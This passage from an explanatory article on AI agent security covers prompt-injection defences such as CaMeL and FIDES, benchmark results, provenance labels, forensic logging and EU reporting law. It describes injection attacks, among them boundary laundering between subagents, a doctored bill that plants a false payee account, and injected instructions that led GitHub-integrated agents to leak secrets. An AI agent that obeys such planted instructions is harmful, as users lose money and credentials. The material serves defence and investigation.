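They call this boundary laundering. An investigator who had only the second subagent's records would find the hostile instruction among that subagent's trusted input. Under their remedy, multi-CaMeL, an instruction to another agent can't depend on any tool's output. Data travels separately, with a record of its origin attached.

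The test used a version of AgentDojo with several agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents was a case of boundary laundering. But the attacks were weak by current standards. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 without CaMeL, so the test can't measure how much protection CaMeL adds to a strong model.

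### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues measured how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks an agent running GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Policy checks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Off | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | On | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | Off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
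| FIDES | On | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Labels and policy checks cut the ordinary agent's average across the four areas from about 84% to 42%. Hiding text in variables raised the average only to about 50%, and in travel FIDES did much worse than the ordinary agent with labels. Hiding text helped little there because the policy allows many of the travel tools even after the agent has read untrusted text, and GPT-4o did not always use the variables correctly. But Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks and none against FIDES with them. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policy checks. Costa and colleagues dismissed these under criteria that exclude, among other things, attacks that only alter text without changing the agent's plan or leaking anything. Inserting a false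 account number comes close to that description, so their count of zero is less reassuring for bill fraud.

GPT-4o is old, and stronger models cope better with these restrictions. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate for those two by less than one additional point. Most failures happened because the planner had committed to a program before seeing the data that showed another step was necessary. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on the original CaMeL, so the test is not fully independent.

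### When nearly everything becomes untrusted

Combining labels can lower trust but never raise it. A single untrusted email makes a summary untrusted, then the plan based on the summary, then every message the agent writes afterwards. Engineers call this label creep. It blocks harmless actions and makes the labels less useful as evidence. An investigator learns little from the labels if nearly every action in the log is marked untrusted, or if the list of possible writers has grown to include everyone the user corresponds with.

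*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates how labels spread when several agents share a task. The simulation uses random tasks with connected tool calls and no language model. Some calls introduce a "sensitive" label, which spreads by the same rule as "untrusted", and the simulation measures the share of calls that end up with it.

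Labels spread least when agents could communicate directly, because an agent that only passes on a message still picks up its label. With five working agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, sending messages through a central coordinator raised the share of labelled calls by about five percentage points compared with the best possible arrangement. Using more agents also reduced the spread but created more connections to monitor. Five fully connected agents have ten connections, and 20 have 190. Limiting the sensitive tools to a few agents helped too. Even the best arrangement left many calls labelled, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs a controlled way to remove labels.

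*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two established ways to do this. Declassification permits a specific release of sensitive information, and endorsement lets someone treat specific untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. FIDES can do something similar automatically by limiting the second model to a yes-or-no answer. An attacker can still make the answer wrong, but one bit is too small to contain an instruction, so a policy can let the planner act on the answer.

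*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) adds user endorsement to FIDES. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. The paper's agent, Prudentia, is also given the policies and takes them into account when it plans. With o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without asking a person anything, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential action.

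These figures assume that people approve what they should and stop every attack. A user expecting an electricity bill would probably endorse the doctored file, and the thief's instruction would become trusted along with the rest of it. A log should therefore keep the original label and record who endorsed the data and what they saw at the time.

Another remedy is to label more precisely. Costa and colleagues describe research by Siddiqui and others in which a program estimates which messages influenced an answer, then has the model rewrite the answer from those messages alone. The new answer needs only the labels of those messages, because the model didn't see anything else. This seems the most promising approach for investigators, since it leaves a shorter list of possible sources and doesn't depend on the estimate being right, but it requires more model calls.

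### What to store

An agent's operator can save more than labels before anything goes wrong, a practice investigators call forensic readiness. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, the 2026 paper by Pustozerova and colleagues, proposes what a report on a compromised agent should contain. Two editors wrote the paper with input from 23 experts in universities and industry. The table combines the paper's main items with the labels described above and the identifier links that Yun and colleagues found so important.

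| What to store | What it helps to establish about the payment |
|---|---|
| The exact context at each step, and any reasoning text | What the agent had read when it chose the payee |
| Versions of the model, the agent program and every tool | Whether a later test uses the same system |
| Every read and write of memory, with a version or copy of outside data | Whether the account number came from an old note |
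| Each delegation, and the identity used for each call | Who or what asked for the payment, and with whose permissions |
| Links between identifiers and records | Which file a label such as "in-3" refers to |
| Origin labels, policy decisions and endorsements | What the payee depended on, and who vouched for it |

The experts want a full copy of any memory that the agent itself can change, and of any other memory or outside data that has no version number. They also want reports to separate what an agent was allowed to do from what it did. For example, a bank assistant may have been allowed to make a payment without asking, but asked the user to approve it anyway.

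Some records need translating before anyone can use them. An agent that operates a browser may log a click by its screen position, while an investigator needs to know that it clicked "approve". Clocks on different machines may also be out of sync, which makes it hard to put several agents' actions in order.

A company that uses someone else's model can't store all of this itself. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that providers have no standard way to disclose evidence to outside investigators. A sensible contract would specify what the provider keeps and who can obtain it.

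The proposal combines experts' opinions, and nobody has tested it on a real incident. The experts leave open which items should be required, how much activity before and after an incident to keep, and how to record failures in which every component worked as designed but the combination did harm. They also haven't settled what the reports are for, which matters because reproducing an attack, deciding who is liable and warning other companies each require different information.

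### Risks of keeping and reporting so much

Privacy, cost and the risk of theft are reasons to store less, and they are stronger for an archive this complete. The experts' list even includes the tokens an agent used to log in, which a thief could use if they still worked. Storing a hash of each token would be safer and often sufficient, as the Trivy attack showed.

A company could also delete the full text after some months but keep the labels, identifiers and hashes for years, since they take up little space and usually reveal less. If the electricity company's original email turned up later, comparing its hash with the stored one would show whether the agent had read that exact version.

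Reporting creates further risks. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who targets a company only because the law will then force it to report, hoping the report will reveal trade secrets. Publishing only totals doesn't fully prevent this. If an agency publishes a total once it has five reports, an attacker could file four false ones, subtract them from the total and learn the details of the fifth. Someone could also take over an agent that writes or analyses reports, or design an attack around what reports leave out.

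The experts therefore separate what a company should log from what it should disclose. For standard reports, they prefer fixed categories to narrative text, and they want the categories to be broad enough that an unusual combination doesn't identify the victim. They point to European aviation, where reporting is compulsory in some cases, but names are removed from reports and people who report are not punished. This seems a good model for learning from incidents, but it would help less with tracing them, because investigators need the details that are removed from such reports.

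### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging and incident reporting, mostly for "high-risk" systems. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) require that logs be recorded throughout a system's lifetime and kept for at least six months. The articles don't specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation, so a company could comply and still have no record of where an account number came from. Six months may also be too short for attacks that build up slowly in an agent's memory.

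Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and has applied since 2 August 2026. But amendments known as the Digital Omnibus have postponed the high-risk requirements in Chapter III, which include the logging articles. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. So the reporting duty has started before the duty to keep the logs that a report would rely on. It is less clear how much Article 73 can require in the meantime, because Chapter III also contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk.

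The Act requires a compromise to be reported only if it causes one of the harms the Act lists. EchoLeak had no known victims, so it would not have to be reported. The electricity bill fraud probably wouldn't either, since a household payment assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk and one lost payment is unlikely to count as a serious incident.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The code of practice for these developers states that nobody can reconstruct all the necessary information after an incident, which is a good reason to record it in advance.

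### Flaws without a public number

Investigators also need to know which weaknesses others have already found. Software companies normally publish a security advisory and obtain a CVE number, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes flaws for which this didn't happen.

Over several months, the researcher Aonan Guan showed that prompt injection could hijack three agents that work with GitHub's automation service: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. By planting instructions in material the agents read, such as proposed code changes, an attacker could use the agents to steal access keys and other secrets. Anthropic paid Guan a $100 reward, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of the three companies published an advisory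 or assigned a CVE number. Microsoft also never assigned a CVE number to Copilot's audit-log flaw.

The Next Web reports that users on older versions remained unaware of the risk, which makes the case for silence weaker here than when a vendor can repair a hosted service for everyone at once. Silence is reasonable then because customers have nothing to install, but it still doesn't help someone investigating a theft that happened before the repair. Even a company that had recorded exactly which version of the tool its agent was running would have found no public entry listing that version as vulnerable.
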